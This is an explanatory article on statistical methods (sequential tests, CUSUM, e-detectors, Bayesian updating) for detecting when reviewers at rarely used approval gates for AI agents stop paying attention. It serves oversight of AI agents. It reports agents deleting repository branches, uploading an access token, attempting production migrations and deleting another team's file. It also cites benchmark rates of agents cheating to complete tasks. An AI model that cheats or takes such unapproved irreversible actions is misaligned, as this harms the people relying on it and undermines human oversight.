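# Detecting inattentive reviewers of AI agents when high-stakes actions are rare

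## Why an inattentive reviewer is hard to notice at a rarely used approval gate

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, send messages, move money or change records. People can undo most of what agents do, but not all of it. Organisations that let agents take irreversible actions often put those actions behind an approval gate, where each one waits until a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer may be a person or an automated monitor, usually a second AI model that decides in a person's place.

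*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to build such a gate. Rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a human reviews whatever the rules don't cover. Actions are sorted by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Too many prompts lead people to approve by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. A designer who takes the risk of reflexive approval seriously ends up with a gate that seldom sends anything to the reviewer, which leaves little evidence of whether the reviewer still reads what they approve.

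High-stakes actions by agents are often well meant. Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. In separate incidents, the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database.

A faulty action here means one that an attentive reviewer should reject. The catch rate is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer rejects, and a miss is a faulty action that the reviewer approves. Careful people can disagree about which actions a reviewer should reject. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats riskiness as a subjective judgement that depends on context and on the organisation's risk tolerance. The arithmetic below assumes that someone can determine afterwards whether an action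 was faulty.

A reviewer who normally catches nine faulty actions in ten and misses one has had a temporary lapse, and will probably catch the next one. A decline is a lasting fall in the catch rate. Replacing or retraining the reviewer makes sense after a decline but very little sense after a lapse. A single miss looks the same in either case, so only later cases can show which one occurred, and at a rarely used gate those take months to arrive.

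Automated monitors don't get bored, but their catch rate can also fall permanently, for example when the agent they watch moves to a new model with unfamiliar faults. "Inattentive" here means any reviewer that stays at the lower catch rate, whatever the cause.

### Who reviews, and what the gate records

Automated monitors took over much routine reviewing during 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that a classifier would replace the user as the default reviewer in new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

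Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

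Those testers were not working on their own projects and were clicking through dozens of prompts, so the result does not directly apply to a gate with a few cases a month. *Oversight Has a Capacity* says that a reviewer who gets five requests a day reads each one carefully, while one who gets five hundred is approving by reflex before the end. This suggests that the reviewer at a rarely used gate would be fresh.

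Reviewers can stop paying attention for reasons other than fatigue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, also describes reviewers who trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task, and who in time lose the skill to judge it. Neither over-trust nor loss of skill obviously requires a long queue. Reid and colleagues warn that weakened oversight can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

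People also remain at the gates where mistakes cost most. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

An approval gate records only the verdict, the time and perhaps some comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records of this kind for 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code and found that their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The study had no measure of code quality, so improvement in the agents could also explain the rise. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations track more, such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each request and how often reviewers override the agent. These measures describe how reviewers work but cannot establish whether a given verdict was right.

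Judging a reviewer's decisions by their outcomes is difficult because the outcomes become known late or never. An approved action may do damage weeks later, or do damage that nobody traces back to the gate. For example, an overly broad access permission can be harmless until an intruder finds it. A rejected action never runs, so unless somebody examines it separately, nobody learns whether the reviewer prevented an accident or blocked sound work.

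Asking the reviewer does not help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent's coding work. They looked busy running tests and inspecting outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

### How often irreversible actions come up

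The broadest figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers of its public API and used Claude to classify them. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

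The 73% is an upper bound on the share of calls with a human involved. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Having a human "in the loop in some way" is also a much weaker condition than having a human approve the particular action. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. The whole sample predates the August change that sent most Claude Code prompts to an automated monitor.

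In the same study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which it says can be perfectly good oversight.

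The shift has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code made new users approve everything by default, so part of the shift may be people changing their settings, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The argument is still plausible for reversible work. It fails for irreversible actions such as sending an email, which have to be reviewed at a gate beforehand because interrupting the agent afterward can't undo them.

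If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 500 calls a month takes four irreversible actions. Busy agents make far more calls than that, so a gate in front of every irreversible action would be used often. A gate is rarely used when an organisation reserves it for the most serious actions and leaves others, such as customer emails, to rules or monitors. Some organisations already send very little to human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%.

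### An example gate

Suppose a gate handles four irreversible actions a month, and 5% of them are faulty. That averages 0.2 faulty actions a month, or one every five months. Suppose also that an attentive reviewer catches 90% of faulty actions, an inattentive reviewer catches 50%, and neither ever rejects a sound action. Then the attentive reviewer misses an average of 0.02 faulty actions a month, and the inattentive reviewer misses 0.1.

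| Average at the example gate | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 48 | 48 |
| Faulty actions per year | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Catches per year | 2.16 | 1.2 |
| Misses per year | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Time between misses | 50 months | 10 months |
| Overall approval rate | 95.5% | 97.5% |

An inattentive reviewer misses five times as many faulty actions as an attentive one on average, but the counts are so small that chance can easily hide the difference. In any one year, an inattentive reviewer has about a 30% chance of missing nothing, while an attentive reviewer has about a 21% chance of at least one miss. In roughly one year in twelve, no faulty action turns up, and the year's verdicts are the same whichever reviewer was on duty.

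The approval rate, which most organisations would check first, is nearly useless here. Most actions are sound, and attentive and inattentive reviewers both approve all of those, so their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, or about one rejection a year. A standard statistical test needs about 560 actions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging an attentive reviewer. The example gate takes nearly twelve years to produce that many. Even then, the test could miss an inattentive reviewer who rejected one sound action in fifty, because their approval rate would be almost the same as an attentive reviewer's.

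All four inputs are assumptions. The 90% is close to what Anthropic's automated monitor achieved on the planted commands, and the 50% is well above the 13.6% that Anthropic's human testers achieved. A reviewer as bad as those testers would miss a faulty action about every six months instead of every ten months, so the problem would be noticed sooner, but still slowly. The calculation also assumes that every faulty action is equally hard to spot, which will not be true of real ones.

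Better inputs are hard to get because, as with judging the reviewer, there are few real cases to measure. Anthropic tested its automated monitor on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in real sessions, and the monitor missed 17% of them. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The set was small because a case counts only if an agent tries something dangerous in real use and somebody captures and labels it. It would take more than 21 years for 52 faulty actions to reach the example gate.

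### A better agent gives less evidence

Suppose the agent improves, and only 1% of its irreversible actions are faulty. An attentive reviewer then misses a faulty action about every 250 months. An inattentive one misses one about every 50 months, the same rate as the attentive reviewer at the original gate. This is mostly good news, because fewer faults do less damage. But a reviewer can also stop reading for four years without missing a faulty action, and nobody will know until the agent's behaviour gets worse again.

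An agent's fault rate can rise quickly when the model behind it changes, because fault rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its measures is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end of the same table, with 62.8%. An organisation that switched from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash could therefore see the rate rise nearly eightfold without changing supplier.

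These are test scenarios rather than live use, and a run in which an agent cheats is not the same as one faulty action at a gate. The estimates are also rough. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. But some of the behaviour would matter a great deal at a gate. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

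### Alarms, delays and the weight of one case

Any method for monitoring a reviewer will sometimes raise a false alarm, which is a signal that the reviewer's attention has declined when it has not. (A reviewer who rejects a sound action makes a wrongful rejection, not a false alarm.) The false-alarm interval is the average time, or number of cases, between false alarms while the reviewer is attentive; statisticians call it the average run length. The detection delay is the average time, or number of cases, from the start of a decline to the alarm.

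The crudest rule is to raise an alarm at every miss. At the example gate, this gives a false-alarm interval of 50 months (200 actions) and a detection delay of 10 months (40 actions). Waiting for a second miss doubles both, to 100 months and 20 months. These figures assume that every miss is discovered immediately. If only half are ever discovered, the crudest rule already has a detection delay of 20 months, and its false-alarm interval is longer only because the organisation doesn't know about the other half.

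More careful methods weigh each case by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the reviewer is inattentive than if they are attentive. Given a faulty action, the inattentive reviewer misses it with probability 0.5 and the attentive one with probability 0.1:

$$\text{miss: } \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{catch: } \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56$$

A ratio above 1 is evidence of inattention, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. If the cases are independent, the ratios multiply. One miss and three catches give 5 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 0.9, so three catches slightly more than cancel a miss. But four faulty actions take an average of 20 months to turn up, and an attentive reviewer may become inattentive in that time.

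A ratio of 5 means that a miss multiplies the odds that the reviewer is inattentive by five. The resulting odds also depend on how common inattentive reviewers are. If they are rare, most misses will come from attentive reviewers having a lapse.

An approval that nobody follows up is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer is attentive. The inattentive reviewer approves 97.5% of all actions and the attentive one 95.5%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02. It takes 78 approvals in a row, more than a year and a half at this gate, to count as heavily against a reviewer as a single confirmed miss. If the agent behaves better, misses and catches become rarer, but their likelihood ratios stay the same.

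The proposals for finding the missing evidence draw on five sources. The first is the gate's own cases. Sequential testing keeps a running score of them and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit, however long that takes. The second is prior knowledge, in the form of an initial estimate of how often reviewers decline, which is revised with each new case. The third is other approval gates. Pooling uses results from several gates or reviewers to judge each one. The fourth is deliberate testing, in which the organisation makes up faulty actions, called planted cases, and presents them to the reviewer as if they were real. The fifth is everyday reviewing behaviour, such as how long a reviewer spends on a request and what they look at, which yields some evidence from every action, including the sound ones.

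## Sequential tests that judge each case as it arrives

Sequential testing uses only the most direct evidence about a reviewer, which is how they handled real faulty actions. Because catching those actions is the reviewer's job, nobody has to argue about whether a planted case was realistic or whether reading speed reflects attention. The organisation also doesn't have to guess how common inattentive reviewers are or assume that reviewers at different gates behave alike. It can set the alarm limit beforehand and tell a reviewer how often the method will wrongly flag them.

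An ordinary significance test assumes a single look at a fixed amount of data. If a manager repeats the test after every miss, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, and eventually the test will flag even an attentive reviewer. Scientists make the same mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

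Looking less often doesn't solve the problem. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) write that rare adverse events in medicine need cumulative monitoring rather than a routine annual examination. Each annual examination of the example gate would cover 2.4 faulty actions on average and ignore evidence from earlier years. A sequential test keeps earlier evidence and accounts for the repeated looks, one after every case.

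### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It decides between two fixed possibilities, in this case that the reviewer has been attentive all along or that they have been inattentive all along.

Each case adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. (Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and all logarithms here are natural ones.) At the example gate the two possible scores are

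$$\ell(\text{miss}) = \ln 5 \approx 1.61 \qquad\qquad \ell(\text{catch}) = \ln 0.556 \approx -0.59$$

and the total after $n$ faulty cases is $S_n = \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n$. The organisation then picks two error rates. Call $\alpha$ the chance of declaring an attentive reviewer inattentive, and $\beta$ the chance of declaring an inattentive reviewer attentive. Wald's thresholds are

$$\text{inattentive if } S_n \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{attentive if } S_n \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

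While the total lies between the thresholds, the organisation waits for another case.

To derive the upper formula, suppose the test stops when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper threshold $A$. Every record that ends there is at least $A$ times as probable if the reviewer is inattentive as if the reviewer is attentive. An inattentive reviewer's record ends there with probability $1-\beta$ and an attentive reviewer's with probability $\alpha$, so $1-\beta$ must be at least $A$ times $\alpha$. Wald set $A$ equal to $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is slightly cautious because the ratio usually overshoots the threshold. The same argument with the two kinds of reviewer swapped gives the lower formula.

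With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the thresholds are 2.89 and −2.25. Two misses at the start give 3.22, which is enough to declare the reviewer inattentive, and four catches at the start give −2.35, enough to declare them attentive. Averaged over all possible records, the test needs 5.8 faulty cases to reach a verdict if the reviewer is inattentive and 6.1 if they are attentive. At one faulty action every five months, that takes about 29 and 31 months. The true error rates are about 3% and 9%, slightly below the 5% and 10% the organisation asked for. No test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*.

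Wald's test doesn't quite suit an approval gate because it assumes that the reviewer's attentiveness stays the same throughout, whereas a decline can begin at any time, including the month after the test has classified the reviewer as attentive. Removing the lower threshold would let the total keep running, but the better the reviewer's history, the longer a later decline would go undetected. While the reviewer is attentive, the total falls by an average of 0.37 per faulty case, reaching about −4.4 after five years. If the reviewer then stops paying attention, the total rises by 0.51 per faulty case and takes about 43 months just to return to zero.

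### Scores that cannot fall below zero

The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes this stored credit. It uses the same scores as Wald's test but never lets the total become negative:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

The test raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, explains that $W_n$ is not allowed to fall below zero so that a deterioration shows up quickly, even right after a run of good results.

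With a threshold of 3, a single miss raises the score from 0 to 1.61, and three catches bring it back to 0. Two misses in a row raise it to 3.22 and set off an alarm. A miss, a catch and another miss bring it to 2.63, just short of the threshold, but one more miss in any of the next three cases sets off the alarm. The exact false-alarm interval is 93 faulty cases, or about 39 years at the example gate. From a score of 0, the detection delay is 5.4 faulty cases, or 27 months.

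E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. If both catch rates are known, it has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same false-alarm interval. Moustakides proved this in 1986, according to Ram and Ramdas (2026) in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. The delay is longest when a decline begins with the score at zero, and shorter when it begins just after an ordinary lapse, which has already raised the score.

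The CUSUM can also be understood as a search over dates. For every past case, one could suppose that the decline began there and calculate the likelihood ratio for everything since. The CUSUM follows the most suspicious starting date. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, the main alternative, adds the ratios for all starting dates together. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a simple way to update it:

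$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1}) \times \text{likelihood ratio of case } n$$

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the decline begins with the current case. During a long run of catches at the example gate, the statistic settles at 1.25. A miss then raises it to 11.25 and a second consecutive miss to 61.25, but a catch after the first miss lowers it to 6.8. With an alarm threshold of 60, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic behaves much like the CUSUM above. Its advantage is that this threshold guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 60 faulty cases, so no simulation is needed to establish that minimum.

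### Charts of the gaps between misses

Hospitals often chart the gaps between rare events instead of counting them. A g chart plots the number of cases between one event and the next, and a t chart plots the time. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* applies both to 2,193 births, of which 16 involved a dangerous lack of oxygen. Most fortnights had no such birth, so an ordinary chart of fortnightly counts was mostly zeros.

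For an average gap $\bar{x}$, the usual limits of a g chart are

$$\bar{x} \pm 3\sqrt{\bar{x}(\bar{x}+1)}$$

An attentive reviewer at the example gate misses one faulty action in ten, so the limits are 10 ± 31.5. The lower limit is always negative, because the square root is always larger than $\bar{x}$. No gap between misses can fall below a negative limit, so the chart's main test can detect an improving reviewer but never a declining one. In the birth data, 518 consecutive healthy deliveries would have signalled an improvement. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends a g chart mainly for detecting improvement and suggests pairing it with a chart of proportions to detect deterioration.

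Limits set directly from probabilities avoid the problem. Liu, Xie and colleagues compared the average time to a signal for several charts, including one that measures the amount of inspection needed to find a fixed number of defects. For a reviewer, the simplest rule of this type raises an alarm after two consecutive misses, the shortest possible gap between misses.

### Exact waits for the simplest rules

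The waits for consecutive misses have exact formulas. Let $q$ be the probability that the reviewer misses a faulty action, $E$ the average number of faulty cases until two misses in a row, and $F$ the average number still to come when the latest case was a miss. Starting afresh, one case passes, and the reviewer either misses it or catches it and is back at the start. After a miss, one more case passes, and either it is a second miss and the wait is over or the count starts again:

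$$E = 1 + qF + (1-q)E \qquad\qquad F = 1 + (1-q)E$$

Solving these gives

$$E = \frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

This gives a false-alarm interval of 110 cases when $q = 0.1$ and a detection delay of 6 cases when $q = 0.5$. By the same reasoning, the average number of cases before an alarm is $1/q$ if any miss triggers it and $(1+q+q^2)/q^3$ if it takes three misses in a row.

| Alarm rule | False-alarm interval (faulty cases) | False-alarm interval (time) | Detection delay (faulty cases) | Detection delay (time) | Average misses by an inattentive reviewer up to the alarm |
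|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 10 | 50 months | 2 | 10 months | 1 |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 93 | 39 years | 5.4 | 27 months | 2.7 |
| Two misses in a row | 110 | 46 years | 6 | 30 months | 3 |
| Three misses in a row | 1,110 | 462 years | 14 | 70 months | 7 |

Raising an alarm after two misses in a row instead of one triples the detection delay but makes the interval between false alarms eleven times as long. In practice, few organisations need false alarms to be rarer than once in a career, and the longer delay means an extra 20 months of inattentive reviewing. Waiting for three misses in a row is far too slow at this gate, though it would work well where faulty cases came up weekly. The same rules run much faster on planted cases, because the organisation chooses how often those arrive.

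A false alarm can also come long before the average interval of 46 years has passed. With the two-in-a-row rule, an attentive reviewer has about a one in ten chance of setting off the alarm within five years.

### How the delay grows as false alarms become rarer

A general law links the two quantities. When false alarms are very rare, the best achievable delay, counted in cases, is approximately

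$$\text{detection delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{false-alarm interval})}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average score per case once the reviewer is inattentive. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how quickly evidence accumulates. For a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50%,

$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

The delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them ten times rarer adds only about 4.5 faulty cases. Those cases might arrive in an afternoon at a busy gate, but they would take nearly two years at the example gate.

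The divergence is bad news for smaller declines. For a fall from 90% to 80%,

$$D = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.044$$

Each case then provides less than a tenth as much evidence, even though the reviewer is missing twice as many faulty actions as before. The two-in-a-row rule needs an average of 30 faulty cases to detect this decline, which takes twelve and a half years.

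The law describes what happens as the false-alarm interval grows without limit, and it can be badly wrong when there are only a handful of cases. For the fall to 50%, it predicts delays of 4.5, 9.2 and 13.7 cases at the intervals of the three run rules, whose exact delays are 2, 6 and 14. For the fall to 80% with an interval of 110, it predicts a delay of 106 cases, more than three times the exact delay for two misses in a row. Raising an alarm at random once every 110 cases on average would do almost as well as that prediction. The law is useful for comparing declines of different sizes, but not for estimating how long a manager will wait for an alarm.

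### Guarantees without an exact model

All the false-alarm intervals so far assume that an attentive reviewer misses exactly 10% of faulty actions and that the cases are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) introduced a family of methods whose false-alarm guarantees need much weaker assumptions.

An e-detector works like a gambler betting that the reviewer is inattentive. At every faulty case, the gambler adds one new unit of money and bets it along with everything held from earlier cases. Each unit bet becomes 5 units if the reviewer misses the action and 0.56 if they catch it. These odds are fair against an attentive reviewer, who misses 10% of faulty cases, because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 is about 1. After $n$ cases the gambler has put in $n$ units and, if the reviewer is attentive, expects to hold no more than $n$. A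 much larger holding is therefore evidence that attention has declined. Formally, an e-detector is a score whose expected value, whenever one chooses to stop, is at most the expected number of cases so far. Raising an alarm when the score reaches $A$ guarantees that false alarms are, on average, at least $A$ cases apart.

With these payoffs, the gambler's holding is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic from above. The betting argument shows that its guarantee against frequent false alarms holds as long as an attentive reviewer has at most a 10% chance of missing each faulty action, given everything that came before. The cases need not be independent, and the 50% catch rate assumed for an inattentive reviewer can be wrong. If an inattentive reviewer catches 70%, the bets pay less and the alarm comes later, but false alarms become no more common. The gambler can also split the money between bets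 suited to declines of different sizes.

Shin and colleagues tested the approach on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to better than +1. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the method signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team in 2014. The example gate would take 34 years to receive 82 faulty actions, the number of games a team plays in one regular season.

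A rule can have a long average false-alarm interval and still raise most of its false alarms early. For example, a rule that flags nine in ten attentive reviewers at their first case, and the rest after 1,100 cases, has an average false-alarm interval of about 111 cases. That is slightly longer than the interval for two misses in a row. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, warns that controlling only the average "permits front-loaded false alarms" and adds a limit on the probability of a false alarm by any given date.

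E-detectors satisfy such a limit automatically. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, state it as

$$P(\text{false alarm within } m \text{ cases}) \le \frac{m}{A}$$

At the example gate, where 12 faulty actions would be typical in the first five years, a threshold of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm in that period to at most about 12%. An organisation that wants a stricter limit can instead cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm about a reviewer. Saha and Ramdas show that detection then takes longer, with a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the decline. Some declines will never be detected under this stricter limit.

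Saha and Ramdas also remove the need to specify an attentive reviewer's catch rate in advance. Their detector looks for a change from the reviewer's earlier behavior. That would be very useful at an approval gate, where the 90% catch rate is a guess, but their results on detection delay assume a long record before the change, and a reviewer who has handled six faulty actions has very little record.

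Ramdas's limit on early false alarms makes it possible to say how much cleverer statistics could help. Suppose that the chance of a false alarm within $n$ cases is at most $n/\gamma$ for every $n$, and let $\mu$ be the average number of cases to an alarm when the reviewer is inattentive from the start. If the cases are independent and alike, then

$$D\mu + \ln\mu + 1 \ge \ln\gamma$$

This inequality holds for any rule and any number of cases, unlike the delay law. The two-in-a-row rule meets the condition with $\gamma = 110$ and takes 6 faulty cases, or 30 months. No rule meeting the same condition can average fewer than about 4.4 cases, or 22 months, so a better method could save at most about eight months. For the fall to 80%, the minimum is about 18 cases, or seven and a half years. Getting a faster answer requires accepting more false alarms or finding more evidence.

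### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Medicine has used sequential tests on much more data. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* re-examined 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007 with a version of Wald's test. The test flagged unusually high mortality six times at three hospitals, while the state's public reports flagged it five times at two hospitals. Each hospital had about 280 admissions a year, whereas the example gate has 2.4 faulty actions a year.

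The medical tests adjust for risk, since some patients are far more likely to die than others. The formula in *Debate* carries over to an approval gate. If $p$ is the chance that an attentive reviewer misses a particular faulty action, and a decline multiplies the odds of a miss by $R$, the likelihood ratios are

$$\text{miss: } \frac{R}{1-p+Rp} \qquad\qquad \text{catch: } \frac{1}{1-p+Rp}$$

The example gate has $p = 0.1$ and $R = 9$, which gives the same likelihood ratios as before, 5 for a miss and 0.56 for a catch. For an obvious fault that attentive reviewers miss only 2% of the time, a miss has a ratio of 7.8. For a subtle fault that they miss half the time, a miss has a ratio of only 1.8, while a catch has a ratio of 0.2, which is strong evidence of attention. Adjusting for difficulty in this way improves the test if somebody can judge how difficult each case is without knowing the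 reviewer's verdict. Hospitals estimate a patient's risk from thousands of earlier patients, but a gate with a few faulty actions a year has no comparable data.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) asked whether such a test would have raised the alarm in two notorious British cases. For heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, it could have signalled once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. For Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, it could have signalled in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. They also tested a team of London heart surgeons, whose results did not differ significantly from those expected.

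The result of a sequential test can depend heavily on the comparator, the rate that counts as normal. With different comparators, the same method gave two dates for Shipman twelve years apart. In the birth data in *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a CUSUM chart signalled better results than expected against a target of 2%, and worse results than expected against a target of 0.1%. At the example gate, the comparator is the 90% catch rate of an attentive reviewer. If attentive reviewers catch only 80%, two misses in a row will raise a false alarm every 30 faulty cases on average, instead of every 110, and an organisation with several gates would soon start accusing attentive reviewers.

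Even the earlier date for detecting Shipman, in 1985, was late, because he had killed more than 60 people by the end of that year, judging by the numbering of victims that Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, take from the public inquiry. Police arrested him 13 years later. Spiegelhalter and Best call him only "theoretically" detectable in 1985, because nobody had data on the mortality rates of family doctors. A later trial on about a thousand doctors did flag him.

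An approval gate has the same weakness when misses go undiscovered. If half of them stay hidden, catches make up more of the record, so two misses in a row appear less often. The average delay for the two-in-a-row rule rises from 30 months to 80.

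## Bayesian inference from a handful of cases

A sequential test can leave a manager without an answer for years, while the reviewer keeps approving irreversible actions. Keeping the reviewer in place is itself a decision, and a manager who sees two or three faulty actions a year has to rely on some opinion about how common inattentive reviewers are to make it. Advocates of Bayesian inference argue that the manager should write that opinion down as a probability, called the prior, let other people criticise it, and revise it by a fixed rule as cases arrive. The revised probability is called the posterior.

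A sequential test limits how often it wrongly flags attentive reviewers. The posterior gives the probability that a particular reviewer is inattentive now, which the manager needs to decide what to do. Slides published by PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, describe a similar decision, in which an operator compares the cost of a safeguard with the probability and cost of the accident it would prevent, and can also pay for more information before deciding. At an approval gate, the manager could get more information by adding a second reviewer for a few months.

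### What a record without misses can show

Suppose a reviewer has caught all of the last $n$ faulty actions. If their true miss rate is $q$, the chance of such a record is $(1-q)^n$. The exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After three catches in a row, which take 15 months at the example gate, the upper bound on the reviewer's miss rate is 63%. An inattentive reviewer misses 50% and has a one in eight chance of catching three in a row, so three catches don't rule out inattention. Bringing the bound below 50% takes five catches, or 25 months, and bringing it down to about 10% takes 30 catches, or twelve and a half years.

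Engineers and doctors often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at $3/n$. It works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ when $q$ is small. For 30 catches it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. For three catches it gives 100%, and for two it gives an impossible 150%.

### Estimating the miss rate

These bounds ignore everything the organisation knew about the reviewer beforehand. The simplest way to include that knowledge is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible miss rates from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which act like a stock of earlier misses and catches. Its height at $q$ is proportional to $q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}$, and the probability of $x$ misses in $n$ faulty actions is proportional to $q^x(1-q)^{n-x}$. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution:

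$$\text{beta}(a,\,b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{beta}(a+x,\; b+n-x) \qquad\qquad \text{average miss rate} = \frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial update. The sum $a+b$ measures how many real cases the prior is worth.

The Jeffreys prior sets both parameters to one half, so it carries only as much weight as a single case and the data dominate the estimate. After three catches, the estimated miss rate is 12.5%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 44%. That is more believable than the raw proportion of zero. But if the reviewer misses the very first faulty action, the estimate is 75%, which few managers would believe of someone they had chosen carefully.

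A beta(1, 9) prior has a mean of 10%, the miss rate of an attentive reviewer. With this prior, a miss in the first case raises the estimate only to 18%, and catches in the first three cases would instead lower it to 7.7%. The estimate moves little because the prior has the weight of ten cases, so it outweighs the reviewer's own record for the first four years at the example gate. The organisation would need a good reason to trust the prior that much.

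### Attentive or inattentive

The beta model estimates a miss rate, but a manager usually wants to know whether the reviewer has stopped paying attention. A two-state model, in which the reviewer is either attentive or inattentive, estimates the probability of this directly. The prior is the initial chance that the reviewer is inattentive. With the example gate's catch rates, each miss multiplies the odds of inattention by 5 and each catch multiplies them by 0.56, as before.

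With a 10% prior that the reviewer is inattentive, the odds start at 1 to 9. One miss makes them 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. A second miss makes them 25 to 9, or 74%, and a catch after that lowers the probability to 61%.

Two misses in a row also set off the CUSUM alarm. On this prior, about one in four reviewers whose record starts with two misses is attentive, compared with almost two in three after a single miss. The manager can also convert the probability of inattention into expected extra misses. An inattentive reviewer at the example gate misses 0.96 more faulty actions a year than an attentive one, so a 36% chance of inattention means about 0.34 extra misses a year. Whether that justifies replacing the reviewer depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do.

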